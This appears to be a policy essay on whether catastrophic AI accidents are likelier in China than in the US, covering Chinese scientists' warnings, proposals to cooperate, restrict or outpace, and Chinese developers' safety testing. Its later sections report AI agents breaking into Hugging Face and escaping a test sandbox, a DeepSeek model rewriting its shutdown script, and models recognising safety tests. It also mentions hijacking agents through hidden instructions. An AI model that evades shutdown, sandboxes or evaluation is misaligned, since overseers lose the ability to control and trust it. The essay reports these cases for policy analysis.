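The Party also has a competing fear, that China will fail to develop. Sheehan reports that Chinese policy advisers often repeat an old Party phrase, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." An official who believes this may see delaying a model as more dangerous than releasing it. Lee (2026) recounts in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing frontier development in September 2026, the foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook".

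In *How China became climate-pilled* (2026), Kyle Chan says that Chinese policymakers had until recently taken large-scale AI risks less seriously than political and social ones such as deepfakes. He gives a useful precedent for how this might change. Policymakers once treated climate change similarly, as mostly other countries' problem, and some commentators in China even called it a Western plot to hold back the country's growth. Then twelve government agencies spent four years studying the effects on China itself. Their 2006 report found that climate change was already threatening the country's ecosystems and food supply, and Chan sees those years as a turning point.

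Chan's account supports the idea that self-interest can make Beijing cautious, but the caution came only after the harm had become measurable in China. Droughts and floods get worse over decades, whereas the first clear evidence of harm from AI inside China might be the catastrophe itself.

### Warnings from Chinese scientists

Some of the most prominent people in China to warn about AI's dangers had already started by 2023, when Kelley thought that few there were speaking out. Sheehan, whose 2024 article is the fullest account of these warnings, begins with Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory and is the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership. In a 2021 paper about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task a human can, Gao and his co-authors considered a system that keeps improving itself until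 it far surpasses people. They concluded that without sufficient countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, had been raising the subject in talks since about 2020. In October 2023 he, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others warned in a paper that unchecked AI could lead to mass deaths and even human extinction. They asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. One co-author was Xue Lan, who chaired an expert committee on AI governance at the Ministry of Science and Technology.

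Xue later took the message to Washington. On 30 April 2026, he spoke about existential risk at a Capitol Hill meeting that Senator Bernie Sanders had called, according to *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), an announcement by Tsinghua I-AIIG, the institute Xue leads. The other Chinese speaker was Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, published Zeng's remarks along with the full transcript.

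Warnings like these probably carry more weight in Beijing than in Washington. Sheehan explains that technology executives dominate the American debate, whereas in China academics fill the government's advisory bodies and officials consult them on policy. Xi seems to have adopted one of the scientists' phrases. In September 2021, Xue's committee wrote that AI should always be "under human control". Xi used nearly the same words in a proposal on global AI governance in October 2023 and was still using them in 2026, though this doesn't prove that the committee persuaded him.

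Sheehan wasn't replying to Drexel and Kelley, and he doesn't claim that the warnings make China safe. He found that China's leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States. The scientists also disagree among themselves. At a Shanghai conference in July 2024, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory, wanted AI research to shift urgently towards safety.

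It can be hard to know how far to trust such statements. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines what Zhou and two other senior scientists, Huang Tiejun and Zhang Bo, have said over the years. The author finds their concern broadly reasonable but sometimes "fuzzy" in the details, and warns that China's political system makes public remarks harder to interpret. A scientist there might exaggerate a concern the leadership has endorsed, or play down one it hasn't.

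The best reply from proponents of the accident argument is that some of China's most respected scientists could warn about catastrophe with official approval and still have little power to prevent one. Yao and Xue are among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written in the association's first year, describes a body with no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website. Its main job was to represent China abroad, although many observers had expected a domestic body that would test frontier models. The article concludes that the association had "taken little substantive action" on potentially global risks, and that China's AI safety field was "far less mature" than America's. Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise judged that the government backed the association mainly to gain a part in global discussions.

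The warnings are also evidence of danger. Yao and Zhou know Chinese laboratories far better than most foreign analysts do, and they are unlikely to have asked for an urgent change if they thought the balance was right. Sheehan noted that university groups produced much of China's technical safety research and that the leading companies published relatively little, unlike their American counterparts. But Hinton and Bengio, who know the Western laboratories equally well, signed the same paper as Yao. Alarm among both Chinese and Western scientists is a reason to doubt the strong form of the criticism, though it is compatible with the weak form.

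### Stereotypes and selected disasters

Another objection is that the case against China relies on a stereotype of a reckless nation and a list of disasters chosen to fit it. This criticism is the hardest to attribute to a particular author. Dong Ting, who writes for a research centre at Tsinghua University, comes close to making it in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), but doesn't quite do so. Dong argues that governments and companies pick the AI risks that suit them. In Dong's account, when Americans stress existential risk from frontier models, they make their own technology companies look like essential partners in controlling it. Europeans stress ethics, where they have experience as regulators. China calls AI safety a "global public good", which challenges Western dominance. Some companies choose safety tests that favour their own methods and suggest that the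 real risk lies with competitors.

By this reasoning, an American think tank that finds the greatest danger in China deserves some suspicion. But Dong doesn't mention Drexel and Kelley or the record of Chinese disasters. The suspicion applies equally to a Chinese scholar writing in *China Daily*, the state newspaper that first published the essay. An argument that suits its author may still be true, and Dong accepts this in general terms, saying that practical safeguards are essential however people define the risks.

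Other writers report facts that fit the objection better, whether or not they meant to support it. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) describes a growing number of sceptics in China's media, universities and policy circles, which weakens any inference about national attitudes from one opinion poll. But many of these sceptics complain about wasted resources, lost jobs and technology that may not deliver the growth people expect. Someone who thinks AI is overhyped may be less worried than others about a catastrophic accident.

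In *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026), a New York Times podcast interview, Chan offers a less flattering explanation for Chinese enthusiasm about AI. He thinks the biggest anxiety about AI in China is the fear of falling behind. Youth unemployment is close to 17%, and more than 12 million new graduates are entering the job market this year, so people use AI because they're afraid that others will use it better. People who use AI for this reason don't necessarily think it is harmless, and they could still cause accidents by adopting tools before they understand them.

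Sheehan makes a related point about China's political leadership in *How China Thinks About AI*, a collection of interviews (Thompson, 2026). He says Americans interpret each safety incident as a sign of how close AGI is, whereas "China evaluates new pieces of evidence without the conclusion in mind." He adds that this doesn't make the people worried about safety wrong. If he is right, a muted reaction in Beijing to an incident may reflect different expectations about the technology rather than indifference to danger.

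The objection about selected disasters is stronger. Drexel and Kelley picked cases in which Chinese officials behaved badly, and such a list can't show how often Chinese projects fail compared with those elsewhere. A critic could compile an equally grim list of American disasters, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill. A fair comparison would also count successes and include industries where China's record is good.

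Drexel and Kelley's best defence is that their claim concerns what follows an accident more than how many accidents occur. Checking whether officials concealed past emergencies is a reasonable way to test that claim. The three health crises they describe also happened under different leaders. The causes they name, censorship and officials' fear of their superiors, are features of institutions and would presumably have similar effects in any country that had them. This answers the charge of stereotyping fairly well, but it does less to support their premise about the Chinese public's attitude to risk.

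### American companies and Washington's excuse

Thorbecke makes the last argument most openly. She writes that China has "burdensome regulations" on AI and that American lawmakers can no longer convincingly use the country as a "boogeyman" to excuse doing nothing. In an earlier column, she observed that Silicon Valley's leaders often cite China as the reason they can't stop racing, although they seem to put the most pressure on one another.

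The political scientist Madeline Carr sees the same habit in proposals for regulation. In *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, Carr (2026) describes Amodei's plan as starting with independent evaluators inside AI companies, moving on to regulation and coordination among democracies, and only then seeking agreements with China. She thinks this treats China as the difficult last participant in a system others must build first, when China already has extensive rules, assessments and technical standards. Carr is writing about who has regulated AI, however, and more rules don't necessarily mean fewer accidents.

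Several other critics critic the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the story of a race serves the companies that tell it. It describes how, the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America "Must Win the AI War". Edelman told Brookings that in the United States the race seemed to him more like an after-the-fact rationalisation of policy. Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, challenges seven assumptions behind Anthropic's view of the competition. Someone could accept all these criticisms of the race and still think that Chinese laboratories are more prone to accidents.

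The argument makes two claims, one about where the danger is and one about how people use the accusation against China. Plenty of evidence supports the second. Thompson, too, often hears that America can't slow down because China won't. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded to Sanders's meeting with the Chinese scientists by saying that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. It would be unfair to blame Drexel and Kelley for this, but their conclusion is convenient for people who want fewer safety measures in America.

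The claim that the danger lies more with American developers than Chinese ones is strongest for the newest abilities, because American companies usually build the most capable systems first. An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to analyse the intrusion after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful, The Straits Times reported.

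However, being behind may make Chinese laboratories less careful. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can "piggyback" on the hard work American laboratories are doing on security and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). This could work well for methods the Americans publish and that suit Chinese models. Otherwise, a Chinese laboratory could develop a dangerous ability without the safeguards an American one had developed for it.

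Chinese developers also don't stay behind for long. In May 2026 Chan estimated the gap at three to nine months, so an ability that only American laboratories have in spring may be in a Chinese model by the end of the year. In August, a month after the OpenAI agent's escape, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round a testing sandbox from Britain's AI Security Institute.

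## Three policies drawn from the same risk: cooperate, restrict or outpace

People who accept that a catastrophic AI accident is more likely in China than anywhere else have recommended three different policies: negotiating safety measures with Beijing, holding Chinese developers back, and getting further ahead of them. Even if the critics are wrong about the risk, other governments shouldn't necessarily negotiate, because if they expect Beijing to break an agreement, they may do better with one of the other two policies. Bill Drexel's emphasis has moved from one policy to another.

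### Cooperation

An agreement helps only if Beijing accepts measures that make accidents less likely and can get its companies to follow them. Angela Zhang prefers cooperation because she thinks American chip controls are part of the reason Chinese regulators are lenient. If she is right, lifting some of the controls should make Beijing less indulgent towards its AI companies. Other causes she names, such as bad news travelling slowly up the hierarchy, would remain.

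Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues for cooperation without assuming that China is especially dangerous. Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, writes that "no responsible country wants to unleash catastrophic risk" and that this shared interest in survival could bring rivals together even where formal regulation fails. He notes that hostile states have worked together on the ozone layer and nuclear proliferation, and that they recently agreed on a UN convention against cybercrime. But a national interest in survival may not be enough. Drexel and Hannah Kelley argue that Chinese officials protect their careers at the country's expense, so the people closest to a fault may still prefer to keep quiet about it.

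In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), Drexel and Kelley made two proposals that sound cooperative. American diplomats would promote global safety standards, and the United States and other countries would watch for safety problems in advanced laboratories around the world and plan for failures that spill across borders.

Neither proposal depends much on Chinese consent. Their precedent for monitoring is US monitoring of Chinese biological laboratories, reactors and space operations, which presumably relied more on intelligence gathering than on invited inspections. Kelley, who wanted democracies to write the standards, told Joe Webster that standards are useful even if some states ignore them, because they provide "something concrete to weigh behaviors against". Zhang wants China as a partner, but under these proposals China would mainly be monitored and judged.

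### Restriction

The 2023 article also called for tighter limits on the commercial flow of "easily weaponized AI research" to China, including through joint ventures and Chinese investments. These limits would address misuse better than accidents, since such research is most dangerous in the hands of someone who wants a weapon.

Chip controls are more relevant to accidents. Drexel told Webster that it was worth limiting China's access to the most dangerous capabilities, and that the chip restrictions were a step in that direction, though nothing was foolproof. This argument assumes that a laboratory with fewer chips will end up with a less dangerous model, rather than an equally dangerous one that it has tested less. Testing also uses chips, so a laboratory that is short of them has to choose between improving its next model and testing its current one, and export controls give it no reason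 to choose testing.

The controls may also have moved some of the risk elsewhere. A shortage of computing power is one reason Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and no one can take back a model once its weights are public.

In practice, supporters of restriction often want it to protect the American lead. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a collection of work by former colleagues of Drexel and Kelley at the think tank, includes a proposal by Janet Egan and Michelle Nie to restrict chipmaking equipment as well as chips. They argue that limits on chips affect what China can buy today, while limits on equipment affect what it can make for years. They want both to maintain and extend the lead.

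For accident risk, however, the size of the American lead may matter less than what Chinese models can do. The controls prevent accidents if they keep those models too weak to cause a catastrophe. But if they only keep American models further ahead, both countries may still build dangerous systems.

### Drexel's turn to outpacing

By 2025 Drexel had made widening the American lead his first priority. In *Promethean Rivalry*, his report for CNAS, he rated the potential for cooperation between the United States and China "medium-low" on catastrophic risk, "low" on the norms of war and on bioethics, and "negligible" on how states use AI to govern and watch their citizens.

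He nevertheless thought that the United States might achieve more by outcompeting China in spreading AI than by making limited safety agreements. He saw Chinese safety culture as the main danger, and diplomats can't easily change the habits of engineers in another country. He also thought that talking about risk put off developing countries, some of which suspect, with Beijing's encouragement, that safety rules are meant to hold them back.

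Drexel also argues that a close race is hazardous in itself. If China won't cooperate and the two countries are nearly equal, he expects a race to the bottom in the norms that govern the technology. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a similar reason for export controls in an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology. He said that if the two countries are neck and neck at every stage, both have economic and military reasons to keep going. A country with a comfortable lead has time to stop and check its models. The case for outpacing depends on the leading country's companies doing so, and they might not.

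Drexel already distrusted Chinese promises in 2023, when he told Webster that China probably wouldn't keep to international norms without "really solid verification", which might come too late to be useful. He then wanted norms, monitoring and chip limits together. The first of the 2025 report's seven main recommendations is to expand the American lead, and none of the seven is to monitor foreign laboratories. He still wanted diplomacy on AI safety, but conducted more quietly. Some of the change may come from the report's wider subject, since it also covers war, surveillance and genetics, where a lead might be worth having for reasons unrelated to accidents.

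Drexel's new recommendation is hard to reconcile with the 2023 article, which argued that countries that are behind gamble to catch up. By that reasoning, a wider American lead should make Chinese developers more reckless. Drexel could reply that a reckless developer does less harm with a weaker model, but this is true only until the weaker model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe. If both countries are advancing quickly, a bigger American lead doesn't stop Chinese models from reaching that point. He acknowledges that safety advocates fear a race for supremacy, but answers that the race is already under way and that there are "no better feasible alternatives".

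### Amodei's plan and Beijing's reply

All three policies appear in Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). Amodei wants developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, because AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better behaved group of agents could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

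*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei on how far American companies can slow down. He would let them slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down more, he argues, those projects would pull ahead and run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Even if the projects avoided an accident, he says, they could dominate democracies militarily.

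Amodei wants Washington to protect the American lead by withholding advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and by cracking down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. These restrictions fit his plan for a slowdown at home, because a longer lead gives American companies more time to work on safety without being overtaken. But Kyle Chan put the lead at only three to nine months in May 2026, and Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two". He needs either a much wider lead or China's agreement to get that much time.

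He accepts this and writes that pacing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China". Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that he has since said he would support a pause in frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China.

Amodei's contrast between careful American companies and careless Chinese ones is the weakest part of the essay. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) objects that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about alignment, and that OpenAI had just admitted to six more cases of "concerning" behaviour by its models. Amodei himself writes that milder versions of the Hugging Face incident had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Warnings from Chinese scientists also count against a blanket claim that China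 is indifferent, although they don't show that Chinese laboratories take enough precautions.

Beijing replied within two days. The foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press story. In *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) reports that the commerce ministry saw the essay as proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Stan remarks that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy.

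The state newspaper *Global Times* gathered three Chinese researchers to criticise the essay. One of them, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, complained that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's help, yet wants to hold the country back and openly wants a bigger American lead. Another, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, noted that Chinese open models are commercial rivals of Anthropic's. People's Daily Online republished the report under the headline *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

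Xiang has a point about the contradiction. Amodei could answer that governments often pressure a rival while negotiating with it, and that China has more reason to accept a slowdown if it can't win the race. But Beijing would have to believe that agreeing might end the chip controls. If it expects the United States to want a lead anyway, it gains little by accepting a slowdown.

### Whether blame makes agreement harder

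It is hard to tell from this episode how much harm the accusation did, because Amodei made it alongside a request for chip controls. The reported replies are mostly about the controls and his motives. Chinese officials would probably have objected to a proposal to cut off chips even if he had said nothing about alignment.

People close to the government also asked for talks despite the quarrel. On 15 September, the day after the foreign ministry's statement, former Chinese ambassador to Washington Cui Tiankai told a security forum in Beijing that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing.

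Restrictions could do more lasting damage than words. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about an earlier piece by Amodei, criticises him for ignoring the "security dilemma", in which a country's rival may mistake a defensive step for aggression and respond in kind. Beijing may see a chip ban meant to prevent accidents as an attempt to contain China. Bauschard adds that a very large American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American companies' work if it thought they were close to AGI.

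Blame probably matters more for the politics of an agreement than for whether Beijing will talk. An American president who has told voters that China is reckless will find it hard to defend an agreement that relies on China's word. Chinese leaders can hardly sign a document that singles out their laboratories as the problem. Amodei's proposal that democracies coordinate before any agreement with China may add to this difficulty. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a system that leaves out much of the world will struggle to achieve verification and legitimacy. China would have little reason to admit inspectors to enforce rules it had no part in writing.

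Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University suggested to the Associated Press that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping need only acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries. Neither would have to admit that his own country's laboratories were worse.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Governments may be able to agree on something without first settling which country is more dangerous. A simple example with invented numbers helps show when that question matters.

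Suppose the chance of a catastrophic accident in any year is 2% in China and 1% in the United States, and that an accident in one country doesn't change the chance of one in the other. The chance of at least one accident in a year is then 1 − (0.98 × 0.99), or 2.98%. The table gives this combined chance after various measures, first with China as the riskier country and then with the two countries swapped.

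| Measure | China 2%, United States 1% | China 1%, United States 2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98% | 2.98% |
| Halve the risk in both countries | 1.50% | 1.50% |
| Halve only China's risk | 1.99% | 2.49% |
| Halve only the American risk | 2.49% | 1.99% |

An agreement that halves both risks lowers the total to about 1.50% whichever country is more dangerous, so two governments that blame each other could sign it without settling that dispute. Halving only China's risk removes a third of the total if China is the riskier country, but only a sixth if the United States is. The case for restricting China therefore depends much more on the accident argument than the case for a symmetric agreement does.

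The example favors restriction because it assumes that nobody reacts. Suppose the controls halve China's risk by keeping its models weaker, but its developers then cut corners to catch up, which raises that risk from 1% to 1.5%. The total is then about 2.5%, and half of the benefit is gone. If American companies respond by hurrying too, and their risk also rises from 1% to 1.5%, the total is back at 2.98%. Nobody knows how strongly developers would react, but in this example a moderate reaction on both sides cancels the benefit of restriction.

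AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less capable American models to draw on. If halving the American risk also took a quarter off China's 2%, the total would fall to 1.99%, the same as if China's risk were halved directly. Slowing American companies needs neither an agreement nor new chip controls. *America First*, a Substack essay, asks whether the United States could pace AI progress on its own, since the need for coordination rests on the fear that China might otherwise overtake it. This option becomes more attractive as the American lead grows.

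The accidents may not be independent either. Developers in both countries use similar methods, and their models may share the same flaws. In the extreme case, the safer country has an accident only in years when the riskier one does too, and the total is the higher of the two risks, 2%. Halving only China's risk would then cut the total to 1% if China were the riskier country, as much as halving both would, but would leave it at 2% if the United States were. The more the risks overlap, the more a one-sided policy depends on targeting the riskier country.

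### The careless partner

The calculation so far assumes that both countries keep the agreement. Sceptics argue that the more careless a state is, the more it needs an agreement and the less likely it is to keep one.

Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that the United States keeps its side and halves its own risk. If China is the careless country, at 2%, its compliance lowers the total risk from 2.49% to 1.50%, or about one percentage point. If China is the careful country, at 1%, its compliance lowers the total from 1.99% to 1.50%, or about half a point. Compliance by a careless China is therefore worth about twice as much, so a 40% chance of it is worth roughly the same as an 80% chance that a careful China complies. The dilemma is real, but it doesn't make an agreement with a careless state pointless.

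An agreement also has to be better than the alternatives. If China is the riskier country, a restriction that works perfectly leaves a total risk of 1.99%, and an agreement improves on that only if China is at least about 50% likely to comply. If restriction leads Chinese developers to cut corners, as in the example above, an agreement is better at almost any chance of compliance.

These comparisons count only accidents. If the United States slowed down while China secretly carried on, the United States could also lose its lead, which Amodei thinks would expose democracies to military domination. Anyone who shares that fear will want much better odds than 50% before supporting a slowdown.

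Carelessness and bad faith may also occur separately on Drexel and Kelley's own account, although the dilemma assumes they go together. Leaders in Beijing might want to keep an agreement but fail because officials or companies hid their mistakes. A promise to report accidents would then achieve little, since the leaders making it wouldn't know what to report. Exchanging safety methods might still work, because engineers can use a better test without admitting mistakes. Inspection would help with both problems, since inspectors might catch deliberate cheating as well as faults that staff had hidden from their own government. Drexel in 2023 and Amodei in 2026 both made verification their condition for relying on China.

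A careful state may also need an agreement more than the dilemma suggests, because the other country's accidents could harm it. If American companies are the more dangerous ones, China has good reason to want limits on them, but it would have to consider whether the United States would honor an agreement. Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins", and he has resisted regulation, arguing that it could help China get ahead.

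## How Chinese developers test and secure their models

The claim that Chinese companies take fewer precautions could mean that they publish fewer test results, run fewer tests, or have models that are more dangerous in use. The clearest figures are about publication, because outsiders can count it most easily. But a company can test a model thoroughly without publishing the results, or publish a long report on a model whose faults it hasn't fixed.

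### How little the companies publish

In October 2026 the Californian research firm SemiAnalysis reported how often leading Chinese developers publish safety results. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and the start-up StepFun. The researchers looked for published results they could match to a specific model and checked whether these had appeared by launch. The two middle rows of the table follow from their figures by subtraction.

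| What the researchers found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result for that model, only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result for that model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

These shares give every release the same weight. Developers often publish a model in many sizes and versions, most of them much weaker than the best one. If a company released ten versions and published a thorough test of only the most powerful, it would score 10%. Starting the count in 2021 also lowers the figure, because language models then couldn't do much damage and few developers anywhere were testing them for dangerous abilities.

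The companies may have run tests that they didn't publish, and some have taken part in tests whose results are mostly anonymous. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, works with an industry alliance to recruit companies for its safety tests. In July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models from three companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT's tests have identified high risks in Chinese models, but that most of the reported results don't name the model. Customers can't use an anonymous result to avoid a risky model, though the developer could still use it to fix the fault.

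No one appears to have made the same count for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually publish safety results with their main models, so a count of each company's best models would very probably favour the Americans. A count of every release would probably favour them less, since American companies also release many small models with little documentation. The 3.6% figure therefore shows that Chinese companies publish very little about safety, but not how far behind American companies they are.

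Some of the gaps concern abilities that matter for accidents. When CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, it found that the company had reported no results on agent security. CAISI ran its own test of hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar event or document that an agent will read. An agent that follows them might do things its user never wanted, so a developer that sells agents has good reason to test for this before customers encounter the problem.

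### From pledges to written policies

Until recently, Chinese companies made most of their safety promises collectively. In December 2024, CAICT's industry alliance released safety commitments signed by 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. These closely resembled the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers from several countries had made in Seoul that May. At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association presented a version with slightly more on frontier risks and international cooperation.

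AI Frontiers found at that time that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy around the world and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. DeepSeek later published a more detailed policy than the pledges had produced, although its absence from the second round of Chinese commitments would have suggested that it was one of the less careful companies.

In July 2025, the research institute Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It was the first substantial Chinese framework for how a developer should monitor and manage the risks of its most capable models. The two organizations also published an analysis applying it to a range of Chinese and foreign models. AI Frontiers called this a significant step for a country where researchers had previously paid little attention to strategic deception or to AI's potential role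 in spreading weapons of mass destruction. The laboratory used Inspect, testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noticed that Chinese and Western evaluators were starting to study similar risks in similar ways.

This framework was not binding, but companies could choose to adopt it. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk". ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) says that the policy refers to the red-line categories in the framework's second version, Framework 2.0. A red line is a level of danger that a developer should not cross. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes models that copy or improve themselves. Self-improvement is a practical concern for the Chinese industry, as Z.ai wants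 its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs.

DeepSeek offers its models both as a service on its own computers and as weights that anyone can download. Under the policy, approval for one channel no longer implies approval for the other. In each of the four risk areas, the company compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones, and puts it in one of three tiers:

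| Tier | How dangerous the model's abilities are | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Its standard safety evaluations |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
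| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin below the red line |

In every tier, DeepSeek must first test the model without guardrails, the filters that a company runs on its own servers to block dangerous requests and answers. The rule is sensible because people who download the weights don't get those filters. DeepSeek also promises to release future models with a statement of the risks it evaluated and its reasons for publishing. Such statements were very rare in the years SemiAnalysis studied.

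The weak point is that the tiers are relative. If a rival publishes a more dangerous open model, DeepSeek can publish a more dangerous model of its own without asking its committee. This makes some sense for misuse, since a criminal who can already download the rival's model gains little from a second one that is no better. It makes less sense for accidents, because a flawed model used by thousands of businesses causes more accidents even if another company's flawed model is already in use elsewhere.

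DeepSeek makes most of the judgements about its models' risks itself. It relies on experts rather than numerical limits, and it doesn't promise to publish its full analysis for the most dangerous tier. A Chinese-language report by Liu (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, says that the ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and teams including safety, legal affairs, product and operations, and may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek requires model evaluators to be independent of release managers, but the committee that makes the final decision includes staff with a commercial interest in releasing. Liu doubts whether companies will strictly enforce voluntary promises when safety and business conflict.

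Other Chinese developers have disclosed less about their decisions. In December, MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version of its new M4 model and said it would offer them to a few Chinese research institutions. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have also reportedly announced restrictions to curb misuse, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper *Global Times*. Restrictions on misuse may do nothing to stop a model from ignoring its user's instructions. DeepSeek is the clearest exception to the 2025 finding, and its policy was only days old when the other announcements came out.

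On 1 December, two days before DeepSeek published its policy, Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Chinese companies were finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. The timing suggests that pressure is growing on the whole industry. How companies handle their next powerful models will show whether the change lasts.

### What outside testers have found

The most detailed outside test of a Chinese model was Concordia AI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, which DeepSeek paid for. Concordia published the results on 26 November 2026. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) says that the fee didn't depend on the outcome and that DeepSeek couldn't revise or veto anything. Concordia isn't a complete outsider, since it helped write the framework that DeepSeek's policy draws on, but its report includes several findings that are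 unfavourable to DeepSeek.

Concordia compared V4 Pro with its April predecessor and with Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. It found that V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of both the best closed models and the best open-weight models in all five areas tested. V4 Pro could help someone find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests, and Concordia thought it might help with practical laboratory problems that can arise in legitimate or dangerous work.

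The findings on loss of control were mixed. The model had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly over long periods. But it rewrote the script meant to shut it down in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. A Chinese AI-safety group had reported something similar a month earlier. It said DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier ones but could still disable shutdown software, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Reuters story.

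Concordia's result exposes a gap in DeepSeek's new tiers, which are based on a model's abilities and not on tendencies such as V4 Pro's rewriting of shutdown scripts. Because V4 Pro is less capable than the strongest open models, it would presumably count as L1, and DeepSeek could publish it without committee approval. DeepSeek does acknowledge in the policy that tendencies matter too, and even an L1 model has to pass the standard evaluations.

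Governments have also tested Chinese models, mainly for hacking ability. On 23 July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3. One of their tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model told about a software flaw can develop a working attack from it (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models, which the study didn't name, averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

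Kimi K3 ranked third in the world for general ability in the same month, so a model can be close to the frontier overall and still far behind in a particular dangerous skill. A low score also doesn't measure how careful Moonshot was. A model that is bad at hacking will probably do less damage to computer networks in an accident, but that would be true even if Moonshot had done no safety testing.

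### Models that recognise a test

All these results are harder to interpret if a model can tell that someone is testing it. In June 2026 Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, reported that Chinese models had gone within a few months from almost never recognising one such test to recognising it at rates approaching those of American models (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*). Its founders tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai with an Anthropic method that puts a model in a fictional situation that threatens its goals or its continued operation. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

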